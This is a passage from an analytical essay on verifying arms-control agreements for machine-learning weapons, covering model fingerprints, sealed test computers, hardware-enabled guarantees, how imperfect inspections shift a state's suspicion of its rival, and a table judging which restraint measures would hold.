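Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them. Inspectors of an ML system would have to examine the model itself, and a rival that obtained a copy could use it or look for inputs that make it fail. The inspected state could also load different software the next day. Both problems are worse for the best systems, which states have the most reason to protect.

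Engineers can get around part of this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Two states might use one as follows:

1. They agree on a test, such as a set of simulated encounters in which a weapon must hold its fire.
2. The owner runs its model through the test on a sealed computer that both sides have examined.
3. The computer reports only whether the model passed, together with the model's fingerprint.
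4. Inspectors later check that weapons in the field carry software with the same fingerprint.

The computer's owner must not be able to alter it secretly. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A small processor beside an AI chip would check that each computation followed agreed rules, and a protective enclosure around both would make tampering difficult. The design would be open so that each side could look for hidden weaknesses.

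The proposal suits large data centres better than weapons. A drone carries a small, cheap chip that an enemy may capture, and the enclosure would have to withstand months of tampering in a government laboratory. Fingerprints also change with every update, and Ukrainian drone units may need updates faster than inspectors could approve them. Above all, the method can confirm that the weapons shown to inspectors run the approved model, but it can't prove that the owner has no others.

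Even imperfect inspections can be useful. In the version of the two-state game where each side copies the other, a state buys once it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival is buying. If its estimate starts at 30 per cent and an inspection that would catch a cheat half the time finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 18 per cent and the state can hold back. If the inspection would catch only one cheat in ten, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 28 per cent, and the state still buys. The result also depends on the state's initial suspicion, which inspectors can't control. A state that starts at 60 per cent would buy even after the better inspection found nothing.

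### Which measures would survive suspicion of a rival?

Governments already weigh restraint against what they think their rivals are doing. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, warns that adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Trump said after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. A promise of restraint has little basis if a state speeds up whether it is behind or ahead.

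The table gives a judgment on whether a state would keep to each measure if it believed its rival was cheating. These judgments are based on the arguments above, and nobody has tested them.

| Measure | Would it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before fielding | Often | A system with a known 8 per cent risk is a bad purchase in the basic two-state game whatever the rival does, but one with a 2 per cent risk is not |
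| Named responsibility and supplier contracts | Mostly | They protect the state from its own officials and suppliers, though a minister in a hurry can waive them |
| Directive 3000.09 | Doubtful | The Pentagon can revise it, and already gives rivals as a reason to do so |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Probably, in a state with secure forces | Such a state gains little from automating the launch |
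| Political Declaration and REAIM principles | Doubtful | Breaking them carries no penalty |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Not without inspection | Each side would fear being the only one to comply |
| Incidents agreement | Probably | Breaches are visible, and a state's own ships are safer if it complies |
| Hardware guarantees | Sometimes | They lower suspicion only about the systems that inspectors see |

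The measures that hold up best are those a state would want even if its rival had signed nothing. Biological weapons offer a precedent. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the 1972 convention that banned them had no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous programme. From 1980 onwards, after an anthrax outbreak near a Soviet military laboratory, the United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating. But American officials had decided that biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, so they did not resume production.

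Few officials think that way about ML. An American general who learned that China had secretly fielded better targeting software would probably ask for the same thing, even if a treaty banned it. The same general might be horrified to learn that China had automated its nuclear launch but still see no advantage in doing the same, as long as American submarines were safe.
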